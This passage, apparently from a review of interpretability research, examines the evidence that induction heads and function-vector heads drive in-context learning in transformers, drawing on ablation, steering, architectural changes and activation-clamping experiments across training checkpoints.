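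Even small models differ in the order in which their parts form. In Muşat and colleagues' network, the first attention layer forms last, and in a simplified network that Edelman and colleagues analysed, the second layer also starts to learn the solution before the first. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unveiling Induction Heads* that a more elaborate two-layer transformer learns a generalised induction head in three stages, with the first attention layer settling before the second. Their proof also relies on simplifications, such as first-layer heads that use only the positions of tokens and not the tokens themselves. In the Pythia language models, Li found that previous-token heads appear first. One plausible reason is that knowing the previous token helps with ordinary text in many ways, whereas in Muşat and colleagues' task it helps only with induction.

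Context length is an even clearer case, because using the theorem to forecast language model training would get the direction of the effect wrong. Under the theorem, the wait grows with the square of the number of pairs, but in the language models that Aoyama and colleagues trained, doubling the context size cut the number of updates before induction heads emerged by about 35%. The two results are compatible because a language model learns from its prediction at every position, so longer sequences provide more training signal per update, while the small transformer is scored on one answer per list.

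Some simplifications that make proofs possible also remove effects that researchers might want to study. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) warns that freezing some weights to force training into stages, or treating heads as if they learned separately, hides how heads influence one another as they specialise.

Applying a simplified model's results to a full network is more convincing when the model predicts something odd that nobody would otherwise have looked for, and the full network shows it. Edelman and colleagues found that their simplified network, while learning to attend to the previous symbol, should also start attending to symbols three, five and other odd numbers of positions back, although this doesn't help with the task. They then found the same pattern in the full two-layer transformer, shortly before its loss dropped. This supports applying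 their equations to a real transformer, though the one they tested was learning sequences made up of only two or three distinct symbols.

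## Removing the circuit from a trained network and from earlier checkpoints

In a network with three coefficients, a researcher can calculate what the loss would be without any one of them, but in a language model they have to remove a part and run the model again. This method, called ablation, is the usual way to follow up a match in timing because it needs no new training. The conclusions it supports depend on how the researcher removes the part, at which checkpoint, and what they measure afterwards.

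### Zero, mean and pattern-preserving ablation

A head's output on a text x can be written as m + d(x), where m is its average output over many texts and d(x) is the rest. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only d(x), the part that can carry information about the text. The two can give different results because later layers adapt to m during training. If a head adds 3 to a neuron's input on every text, training will have adjusted the neuron's other weights to account for it, and zeroing the head may stop the neuron from activating on any text. The loss would then rise, even though the constant carries no information about the text.

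The result of mean ablation depends on which texts are used to compute the mean activation m. If every text is a request for a French translation, m may encode that task, and the ablated model would then keep the information the researcher meant to remove.

Olsson and colleagues used a narrower method, pattern-preserving ablation. A later head's output at position i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight on position j and vⱼ is the information the head takes from there. Removing an earlier head normally changes both. Olsson and colleagues instead run the model once to record every attention weight, then run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero and all attention weights held at their recorded values. Only the v terms can change.

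Freezing the attention weights hides the contribution of the previous-token head, which is half of the induction circuit. This head gives the induction head something to match, which affects where the induction head attends. With the weights frozen, the induction head still attends to the right token after the previous-token head is removed, so the previous-token head will look unimportant for induction, however much the circuit depends on it.

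All three methods test only the first of the three claims, that the circuit carries out the capability, and only for the checkpoint where researchers apply them.

### Single heads in small models

Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from their small models at every checkpoint, for more than 50,000 ablations in all, and measured the effect on 10,000 texts. From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference in the models without MLPs.

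Attention-only models suit this experiment best. Apart from a final rescaling, each logit in such a model is a sum of terms from the heads and one term that depends only on the current token, so all of the gain from context must come through the heads. If the attention weights are frozen, removing a head subtracts every term that includes it.

The token-loss difference is still an awkward measure for ablation, because removing most of the *other* heads raised it. Suppose an ablation raises the loss at the 50th token from 3.0 to 3.3 nats and at the 500th from 2.6 to 2.7. The model has become worse at both positions, yet its score has risen from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model can predict some tokens either through ordinary prediction or from context, so context makes more of a difference when ordinary prediction is damaged.

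They also used a measure that avoids this problem. They measured how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed between the start and end of the phase change, and compared these changes with those that each ablation produced. Removing an induction head changed the losses in roughly the opposite direction, as if it undid part of the phase change. This is better evidence than the score alone because it takes into account which tokens improved.

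Removing a circuit from a trained network isn't evidence about what happened when the circuit and the capability appeared together. The six-layer attention-only model has a head that is not an induction head and develops in the second half of training, yet removing it also looks like reversing the phase change. The phase change happened early in training, so this head can't have produced it and must have come to support the same predictions afterwards.

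Olsson and colleagues draw weaker conclusions for small models with MLPs. They rate the evidence that induction heads contribute some of in-context learning as strong, but the evidence that they contribute most of it as only medium. The heads' contributions no longer simply add up, because an MLP can respond to combinations of heads. Removing a head may push an MLP's neurons outside their usual range and do damage even if the head had no meaningful role. An MLP may also need only one of two heads, so removing either one alone has little effect. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one particular induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from removing the others, and the researchers could not say what that head does.

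A drop in performance after ablation also doesn't show what the head was doing. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported testing this in two-layer attention-only models. He replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised rule and measured how much of the damage from ablation this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%. Simple induction rules therefore left roughly a quarter of the induction head's effect on the loss unexplained.

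There are no ablations of the full-scale models. The computation needed for a complete set grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger needs about ten thousand times as much. The 2022 evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models is therefore mainly correlational.

### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran ablations on larger models and compared induction heads with what they call function-vector (FV) heads, another candidate explanation for in-context learning. Two other research groups had found that a few heads carry a function vector, a compact encoding of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. If the examples pair words with their opposites, for instance, the vector represents something like "give the opposite". Adding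 the vector to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

They studied 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they measured attention on repeated random tokens, much as Olsson and colleagues had. Finding FV heads took three steps:

1. For each task, they averaged the head's output over prompts with ten correct examples.
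2. They made a corrupted version of each prompt by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on the corrupted prompt with the head's output replaced by the average from the first step, and recorded how much this helped.

The FV score is the difference

P(correct answer | corrupted prompt, head's output replaced) − P(correct answer | corrupted prompt),

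averaged over tasks and prompts.

For each kind, Yin and Steinhardt took the 2% of heads with the highest scores. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. FV heads also tend to be in slightly later layers than induction heads. But in most models, the typical FV head has a higher induction score than about 90–95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranks about as high on FV score. Removing many induction heads will therefore also remove heads that partly act as FV heads.

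### Removing one kind and keeping the other

To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt used what they call ablation with exclusion. They kept the top 2% of FV heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing FV heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads by mean ablation and compared the results with those from removing the same number of heads at random. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts.

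Without exclusion, removing either kind of head lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing FV heads lowered it most. The gap between the two kinds was larger in larger models, but it closed as more heads were removed, probably because the two sets increasingly overlapped. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered few-shot accuracy considerably. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

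The results were different for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing FV heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no clear effect beyond that of removing random heads. This seems to conflict with the 2022 ablations, which had their clearest effects in small models, but the experiments differ in several ways. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time with attention frozen, and their strongest results come from models without MLPs.

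Yin and Steinhardt conclude that FV heads drive few-shot performance, and that the choice of metric explains most of the disagreement with earlier work. The claim about the metric is convincing because the same ablations on the same models give different rankings of the two kinds of head depending on the metric used.

The researchers' comparison favours FV heads in one respect. They selected FV heads by their causal effect on few-shot answers, and induction heads by where they attend on random tokens. Heads chosen for their effect on few-shot answers are more likely to matter when the test is few-shot accuracy. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing rules out heads that merely suit particular tasks, but it doesn't make the two selection methods equivalent.

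Exclusion also decides in advance which behaviour to credit for the effect of shared heads. It shows that removing induction heads without strong FV scores causes little loss of performance, but for a head that scores highly on both, removing the whole head can't show which of its two behaviours mattered. In the seven models without overlap, exclusion makes no difference until the experimenter removes more than 2% of heads, because up to that point there are no shared heads to exclude. Any difference between the two experiments in those models comes from heads further down the rankings.

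Further support for FV heads comes from adding their output instead of removing it. Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to prompts with shuffled answers and used vectors from random heads as a comparison. With the function vectors, most models recovered most of their normal accuracy, though Pythia 2.8B did not. In the other models, the output of these heads is therefore largely sufficient to set the task, as well as necessary for doing it well.

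### Tasks whose answers appear in the prompt

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They used Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, both larger than any model in Yin and Steinhardt's study, so model size doesn't explain the disagreement.

In Crosbie and Shutova's main tasks, the model sorts short sequences under meaningless labels. In one, four letters that repeat a pair, such as X H X H, get the label "Foo", and random letters get "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". They took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with averages over ordinary English sentences. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

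They also used attention knockout, which leaves a head in place but stops it from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. This removes the induction pattern but keeps the head's other functions. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, as a percentage. Guessing would score 50.

| Task | Intact model | 3% induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked in those heads | 3% random heads removed |
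|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letter pair | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Repeated final letter | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Word categories | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so 3% is about 31 heads. Removing only the top 1%, about ten heads, lowered accuracy on the letter-pair task to 59.7%. On ordinary language tasks, ablating induction heads left few-shot accuracy close to the models' accuracy with no examples.

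These results show that the ablated heads matter for the tasks, but they are weaker evidence that induction is the reason, because Crosbie and Shutova didn't control for function-vector scores. On word categories, removing the heads lowers performance by 30 points, and blocking only their induction pattern lowers it by 17. More than two-fifths of the damage therefore comes from something else these heads do, as one would expect if some of them also carried function vectors. On the letter tasks, blocking the pattern does over 80% as much damage as removing the heads.

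Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" both appear among the examples, so a head can find the right answer by attending to the label of a similar example and copying it. Induction heads that match examples loosely are well suited to this. When the task is to give the opposite of a new word, however, the answer may appear nowhere in the prompt. Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's experiment on only the induction heads with low FV scores would show how much of the effect is due to induction.

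### One head at a time, with controls

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed the single strongest induction head from each of eight small models in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. Saldaña Ulloa measured how well the models completed copied sequences, a task that should suit an induction head perfectly. For comparison, Saldaña Ulloa removed 24 random heads, one at a time, and the whole MLP block in the induction head's layer.

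All eight heads attended almost entirely where an induction head should, with scores between 0.87 and 0.98. Yet removing them did clearly more damage than removing random heads in only three models. The effect was 9.6 standard deviations above the random average in OPT-125M, 4.3 in Pythia-160M and 2.1 in Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 models, it was weak or absent. (With 24 random heads for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/25, or 0.04, so the p-values can't separate the strong effects from the marginal one.)

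One plausible reason for the weak results is that other heads in the GPT-2 models do the same job. Singh and colleagues found redundant induction heads even in a small network. A near-perfect prefix-matching score shows that a head performs induction, but not that removing it will hurt the model's performance.

Removing the MLP block did at least as much damage as removing the induction head. In Pythia-70M, it lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. This is weak evidence that the MLP is the better candidate for an induction mechanism, because the block adds to the vector at every position and every later layer uses the result, so removing it can break copying even if it has no specific role in copying. Without the 24 random heads and the MLP block for comparison, the drop of 1.41 would look like stronger evidence for the induction head's role than it is.

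Saldaña Ulloa also tested a capability that the ablation should not affect. Models predict real words better than impossible letter strings, and in Pythia-160M the difference was 4.32 bits per byte. Removing the strongest induction head changed the difference to 4.36. This supports a specific role for the head in copying, because an ablation that disrupted the model generally should have affected the prediction of real words as well.

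### Heads that change role during training

All the ablations of larger models were done at the end of training. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation confirmed at one checkpoint may not hold at others. Yin and Steinhardt measured how much heads change during training by scoring those of all seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training.

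Many FV heads started as induction heads. Their induction scores were at first comparable to those of dedicated induction heads, then fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from an FV head to an induction head, but induction heads form so much earlier that a head had little opportunity to be an FV head first.

Their preferred explanation is that induction is a stepping stone. It helps the model learn the more complex mechanism, which then replaces it. This does not explain why some FV heads never had high induction scores. The other explanation is that these heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention has to serve several purposes. But this does not easily explain why removing FV heads with low induction scores does so much damage.

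The stepping-stone explanation is itself an argument from timing. Some heads were induction heads before they became FV heads, and the researchers infer that the first mechanism helped the second develop. But both changes could have the same causes, such as the head sitting in a suitable layer and receiving useful information from earlier heads. Yin and Steinhardt recognise that a proper test would require removing induction heads during training and checking whether FV heads still develop.

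Few-shot accuracy also starts to rise when induction heads appear, about 15,000 steps before FV heads do. Removing the pure induction heads from a finished model barely affects its few-shot accuracy, but earlier checkpoints may have depended on them. Testing this would mean ablating the heads at an early checkpoint, such as step 4,000, rather than at step 143,000, when training ends.

### Readable information that has no effect

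In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) repeated an intervention across training, using steering rather than ablation. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to see whether the output changes. Xun used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each and on four families of tasks. At each checkpoint, Xun trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a variable from the model's internal vectors, and then shifted those vectors in the direction the probe used.

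The probes were almost perfect from the first checkpoint, at step 1,000. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, was at least 0.99 for every model. The models' outputs carried much less of the information early on. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the output's AUROC was 0.52 at first, barely better than guessing, and reached 0.91 only at the end of training.

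Steering in the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the output the wrong way. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. If steering never worked and the results followed a normal distribution, about two of the 48 would fall outside the threshold by chance, so five exceptions are not many.

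The subtitle of Xun's study says representations become readable before they become causal. The results show that they become readable, but they show no lasting causal effect, even at the final checkpoint. They don't rule one out either. The largest effect was 0.016 on the answer score, below the experiment's noise level of about 0.03 in the two largest models. Larger pushes along the probe's direction didn't help, but later layers may use a different direction. Removing the information and checking whether the answers get worse would be a more direct test.

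The probe results are more useful for arguments from timing. A researcher who dated a mechanism by when probes could first read its information would place it at or before step 1,000 in every model, thousands of steps before the model's answers showed much sign of it.

### A circuit whose effect reverses

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found interventions that improve performance early in training and damage it later. Their task uses sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the model should continue with the name that occurs once. They measure its preference as

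logit of the correct name − logit of the repeated name.

Early in training, Pythia models do worse than chance at choosing between the two names. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 32% of the time, and its average preference for the correct name was −0.753. By the end of training, that preference was +3.790. Nine other training runs of the same size also fell below chance. The model's loss on ordinary text kept falling during the dip, so the dip was not visible in the loss curve.

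Dahiya and Blondin first replaced the model's internal vectors at the second mention of the repeated name with random vectors of the same length. This raised the average preference by 0.920 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.126 at the end of training, so the information at that position reduces the preference in the early model and increases it in the finished one.

They then looked for the heads responsible. They selected heads that favoured the repeated name on one set of prompts, then used different prompts to test the effect of replacing those heads' outputs with an average from sentences without a repeated name. This improved the preference for the correct name by 0.804 in the official 160-million-parameter model, 0.285 at 410 million and 0.381 at a billion. Giving these heads the other name at the first mention shifted their support to that name, so the heads were copying whichever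 name they read.

A different head corrects the error later in training. In the smallest of the three models, one head does the most to suppress the repeated name at the end of training. At step 2,000, that head gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention. By step 3,000, it gave 85%, and accuracy was recovering.

So far, the only evidence that the suppressing head contributes to the recovery is that their timing matches. Dahiya and Blondin strengthened this evidence by copying that one head's weights from the finished model into the model at its worst checkpoint. In the smallest model, the preference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, which is 35% of the way to its final value. They also removed the head from each finished model and divided the resulting drop in preference by the total recovery, which gives a second estimate of the head's share.

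| Model size | Recovery gained by adding the mature head early | Recovery lost by removing it at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 35% | 59% |
| 410 million | 68% | 46% |
| 1 billion | 41% | 42% |

In two of the three models, the estimates differ widely. In the smallest model, the head contributes more in the finished network than in the early one, presumably because other parts that work with it have developed. In the 410-million-parameter model, it contributes less at the end, when other parts can produce some of the same improvement. Ablation therefore can't give a single answer to how much of the recovery this head caused.

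Transplanting the weights comes closer than ablation to testing whether a circuit's formation caused a change, because it adds the new circuit to the old network. But the transplant doesn't involve training, so Dahiya and Blondin can't say why copying develops before suppression, or whether suppression would have developed without copying. They note that answering these questions would require changing the training data or intervening while the model learns.

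### What ablation and timing each miss

Ablating a single component can give a badly wrong estimate of its contribution, as two extreme cases show. Suppose heads a and b both have strength 1. If performance is max(a, b), each head fully backs up the other, so removing either one leaves performance unchanged. If performance is a × b, removing either one reduces performance to zero. A researcher who ablated the heads separately would attribute 0% of the capability to each head in the first case and 100% in the second, though the heads contribute equally in both cases.

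Removing heads in groups reveals backups, but it increases the risk of removing something else too, as happened when induction and FV heads overlapped. Backups don't affect timing evidence in the same way. If two redundant induction heads form at step 1,000, their scores rise then, whether or not both are necessary.

Unlike timing, ablation can show that a component that appears alongside a capability doesn't contribute to it, as with component c in the model with two skills that share a factor.

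Removing a circuit from a trained network or an earlier checkpoint doesn't show whether the network needed that circuit to learn the capability. The finished models need FV heads for good few-shot performance, but if training had blocked those particular heads, others might have learned to do the same thing. Removing pure induction heads from the same models has little effect, but those heads may have been essential earlier, while the models were learning. Testing either possibility would require changing the training run.

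Barez and colleagues argue that the timing of a circuit's formation can help provide causal evidence that no single checkpoint can. Their example is Olsson and colleagues' changed architecture, which lets induction heads form within a single layer and makes the transition happen earlier in deeper models. The evidence in that example therefore comes from an intervention, not from timing alone.

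## Making a circuit easier to form or fixing part of it during training

Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause the gain from context by changing the architecture so that the heads could form more easily. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues supplied parts of the induction circuit ready-made and let the network learn the rest.

### Smeared keys

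In an ordinary one-layer transformer, the key at each position depends only on the token there, so a head can't look for a token by what came before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by mixing each key with the key of the previous token. For a given head, the new key at position j is

σ(α) × kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) × kⱼ₋₁,

where σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. Each head has its own α, which training adjusts along with the other weights. They call these smeared keys.

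With this change, one head can do what otherwise takes two. Suppose the query for "Mrs" scores 10 against the ordinary key for "Mrs" and 0 against every other key. With ordinary keys, the head at a second "Mrs" attends to "Mrs" and copies it. If σ(α) is 0.1, the score of the "Dursley" that followed the first "Mrs" rises to 9, and the score of the first "Mrs" falls to 1. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so "Dursley" gets e⁸ (about 3,000) times as much attention as the first "Mrs". The smearing affects only the keys, so the head copies "Dursley" alone.

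Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, smearing the keys should make one-layer models go through the phase change and might make deeper models go through it earlier. If the heads are only one of several major mechanisms, part of the gain should come early and the rest at the usual time.

Olsson and colleagues trained each smeared-key model alongside an otherwise identical control. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, but its control did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than its control. They state the two-layer result for "two-layer and larger" models, but they present smeared-key models of only one and two layers.

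This is much stronger evidence than a match in timing. The smeared-key models and their controls had the same data and training schedule, so neither the data nor the schedule can explain the difference between them. The one-layer result also weakens the case for the most plausible common cause, a general ability to combine layers, because the token-loss difference rose even though the model had only one layer.

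Barez and colleagues describe the experiment as an intervention on the formation of induction heads, but it directly changes the keys, and other mechanisms could use the new keys too. For example, a head might learn to attend to words that follow "said", because they are often names that will come up again. That would improve predictions late in a text without induction. There are few such alternatives, but the experiment doesn't rule them out.

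Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain in in-context learning. A small model with few other mechanisms available can achieve the gain once it can form these heads, so they are close to sufficient there. The experiment doesn't show that they produce most of the gain in a 40-layer model, which can combine its heads in many other ways, or that the mechanism stays the same for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

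### Other ways to make induction easier

The smeared-key prediction depends on ordinary one-layer models being bad at induction, and there is a proof that they are. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, measure a transformer's size as

number of heads × embedding dimension × bits of precision.

"One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task" proves that a one-layer transformer's size must grow at least in proportion to the input length to solve that task. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and only its precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

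The proof uses a sequence in which every second token is a bit, either 0 or 1. A question mark comes before one of these bits, and the network must output that bit after a second question mark at the end. In a single layer, each bit contributes to a head's output in the same way wherever the first question mark is. The combined contribution must therefore contain enough information to recover any of the bits, which takes as much storage as the bits themselves. Smeared keys avoid this requirement because they make a bit's key also depend on the token before it.

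The theorem describes how size must grow, and it doesn't prove that Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models were too small. They had 12 heads and an embedding dimension of 768. Multiplying these by 16 bits of precision would give a size of about 147,000, far more than their context length of 8,192 tokens. Experiments, rather than the theorem, show that these models didn't learn induction by some roundabout method.

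Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, mix both the keys and the values with those of the previous token. A one-layer model with this change learned induction perfectly on random sequences, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. Giving the ordinary model four layers didn't help it learn faster. The change made no difference when models had to memorise which token follows each of about 200 token pairs, so it doesn't make all learning easier. They also report better performance or faster convergence in language models with more than 10 billion parameters. Induction heads may well be the reason, but we can't tell from overall performance, because every head in these models gained direct access to neighbouring tokens.

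Researchers can also leave the architecture alone and change how much each token counts in the training loss. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters to estimate how each token in the training text affects each attention head. They identified a group of tokens, mostly repetitions of an earlier pair, that promote the induction circuit. They then trained new models in which errors on these tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual, with four models at each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At higher weights, they formed sooner and had higher prefix-matching scores. Models trained normally had one or sometimes two induction heads, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

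So researchers can speed up or nearly prevent the circuit's formation on natural text. But they can't tell from this experiment how much the heads contribute to the loss, because the new weights also directly change how much training rewards predicting repeated text. With a weight of 4, training pushes the model harder to improve at this prediction by any available means.

Another of Wang and Murfet's experiments shows that an intervention can have the predicted effect for a different reason than expected. They returned to the bracket task in which a network can learn either to count brackets or to check their nesting, and added training strings meant to make the counting rule harder to fit. As intended, more networks learned the nesting rule. Average accuracy rose from 31% to 50% on separate test strings where the two rules give different answers and nesting is correct. But when Wang and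 Murfet measured the two solutions, they found that the added strings had instead made the nesting rule easier to fit.

### A task that requires learning from context

Singh and colleagues wanted to know why an induction circuit forms so suddenly. They trained small two-layer transformers without MLPs, with eight heads in each layer, on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. A separate, fixed image network turned each character into a vector. Each training sequence shows two different characters with a label after each, and then one of the characters again:

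A 0 B 1 A

The correct output here is 0. There are 50 characters and five labels, and the characters' labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so remembering a character's label from earlier training does not help.

The network soon reached 50% accuracy and stayed there for a long time. Guessing among five labels would give 20%, so it had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which of them was correct. Then accuracy jumped to 99.99%. The network did well on characters and pairs of labels it had never seen, which rules out memorisation. During the jump, heads in the second layer began to attend more to the correct label than to the wrong one. Head 3 was the first to do this and came to do it most strongly.

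So far, the evidence is the same kind of match in timing as in language models. Removing second-layer heads one at a time from the finished network hid a large contribution, because the remaining heads could make up for each loss. Removing Head 3 lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other second-layer head had almost no effect. But when Singh and colleagues removed every second-layer head except Head 3, accuracy was still 98%. The other seven heads together did about as well without Head 3.

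### Training with a single head

Although these heads are redundant in the finished network, all of them may still have been necessary for learning. Singh and colleagues tested this by retraining the network from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head switched on throughout. They did this for each of the eight heads, and every network learned the task almost perfectly, though later than the full network.

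This directly tests whether the capability could have developed without a particular head. In this setup, it could have developed without any one of the eight heads, including Head 3. But each network still had a second-layer head that could perform induction, so the experiment doesn't test whether the task can be learned without any induction heads.

The order in which heads form isn't a reliable guide to how quickly each one learns alone. Head 1 was the second to form in the full network, but the third slowest when trained alone. When Singh and colleagues trained Head 3 together with any one of the other heads, the loss fell almost as early as in the full network. So how quickly a head develops in an ordinary run depends partly on which other heads are present.

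### Clamping parts of the circuit

To study the jump, Singh and colleagues kept only Head 3 in the second layer and used clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the network trains normally. The idea comes from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to switch particular neurons on and off.

Their reasoning follows the three-factor product model, in which a part improves smoothly only if the parts it depends on are already in place. If the loss still jumps after the researchers have supplied some parts of the circuit, the remaining parts must still be holding each other back. They tried five clamps:

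| What the researchers supplied | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Plateau and jump, much as before |
| Attention to the previous token and copying of its identity | Matching, copying to the output | Jump in under half the usual time |
| Previous-token copying and matching | Copying to the output | Smooth exponential curve |
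| Copying to the output | Previous-token copying, matching | Short plateau, then a quick jump |
| Previous-token copying and copying to the output | Matching | Close to exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the jump. In the example sequence, the first records at the position of label 0 that character A came before it. The second matches the final A to that record, and the third copies the 0 to the output. Most earlier researchers concentrated on the first two and assumed that copying to the output was easy. But when Singh and colleagues supplied everything in the first layer, the loss still jumped, which suggests that matching was not the only difficult step left.

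The evidence is least direct for previous-token copying, because none of the five clamps leaves it as the only thing to learn. Singh and colleagues instead infer its role by comparing runs. The loss still drops suddenly when only copying to the output is supplied, but the curve is much smoother when previous-token copying is supplied too. This is good evidence that having to learn both previous-token copying and matching slows the learning of each, but it doesn't show that previous-token copying would develop smoothly by itself.

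The choice of what to clamp also matters. Singh and colleagues fixed activations instead of weights because the effect of fixing weights depended on which network they came from. When they froze the first layer's weights at values taken from a trained network, learning was much faster if that network had the same random start than if it had a different one. All the donor networks had learned the task, but each encoded information in the residual stream in its own way, and the second layer had to learn to read that encoding.

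Clamping activations can still have unintended effects. Making one first-layer head attend to the previous token had little effect, but doing the same to all eight severely slowed learning. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally help with copying to the output and that the clamp prevented this. In the finished network, accuracy fell to 34% when they removed the five first-layer heads that don't attend to the previous token and preserved the second layer's attention patterns.

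Some clamps also make the task easier. The clamp for previous-token copying keeps the copied characters separate from the original tokens, while an ordinary network would have to disentangle the two. The clamp for copying to the output rules out every label that isn't in the sequence, so the network starts with the 50% solution instead of having to learn it. The shape of the loss curve is therefore more informative than how early the loss falls.

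### Why more characters or labels delay the jump

Singh and colleagues then used the clamps to explain why the jump came later when the training data had more characters or more labels. The two delays look alike in the loss curve but have different causes.

When the network had to learn only matching, adding characters slowed it down but adding labels didn't. The reverse was true when it had to learn only copying to the output, and there adding labels slowed it considerably. This makes sense because a larger set of characters requires more precise matching, and a larger set of labels gives the network more to copy. Supplying only previous-token copying would not have revealed the difference, because the network then has to learn both matching and copying to the output, so either change in the data delays it.

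The results for the three subcircuits were consistent when the researchers repeated the experiments with five random starts. The effects of adding characters and labels were slightly less consistent, and ordinary networks sometimes learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10.

### The objection to progress measures

Singh and colleagues argue that progress measures would not have found these parts. To test this, they took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave the second-layer head perfect attention to the correct label at each one, and recorded the loss. This should isolate copying to the output. Copying developed sooner than the rest of the circuit, but the loss still dropped abruptly. A researcher with only these checkpoints might conclude that copying itself has interacting parts, whereas in the clamped run it developed smoothly.

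The same objection applies to restricted and excluded loss in the grokking experiments. Both measures intervene on the network at every checkpoint, so they give causal information about what it relies on at that moment. But they can't show how one part of the circuit would have developed if the others had been ready earlier.

I think the objection is right, but it doesn't make progress measures a poor substitute for clamping in general. In the ordinary run, copying did develop abruptly, as the progress measure showed. The smooth curve describes a network that the researchers had altered. We need measurements from a particular training run to know what happened in it, and clamping to know why.

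Progress measures need only saved checkpoints, whereas clamping needs the training data, which the developers of large models often keep private. Singh and colleagues estimate that a step of clamped training takes about three times as much compute as the same step of a progress measure. But clamped networks learn faster, so the whole experiment could take less compute.

### What a clamped network can't settle

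These networks are so tiny that an ordinary training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. Language models have many more heads, and Xu found that some of their strongest induction heads later stop performing induction. Clamping such a head for the whole run would prevent that change.

The task also favours induction unusually strongly, because the answer is always in the sequence and the network can't succeed without using the context. A language model can lower its loss in many other ways while its induction circuit is still forming. The three subcircuits that produce the jump on Omniglot therefore may not be the ones that produce the bump in a language model's loss. The experiments also provide no evidence about abstractive tasks, whose answers the network can't copy.

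Clamping part of a network can also lead training to a solution it would not ordinarily reach. Singh and colleagues forced one second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label and left the other heads active. The network still learned, and the clamp made its loss fall smoothly. It copied both labels from the sequence and then subtracted the wrong one. This "anti-induction" doesn't normally appear when there are more than two labels, and Singh and colleagues suspect that imperfect versions of it work too poorly for training to find it. If a capability still appears under a clamp, researchers therefore have to check how the network is producing it.

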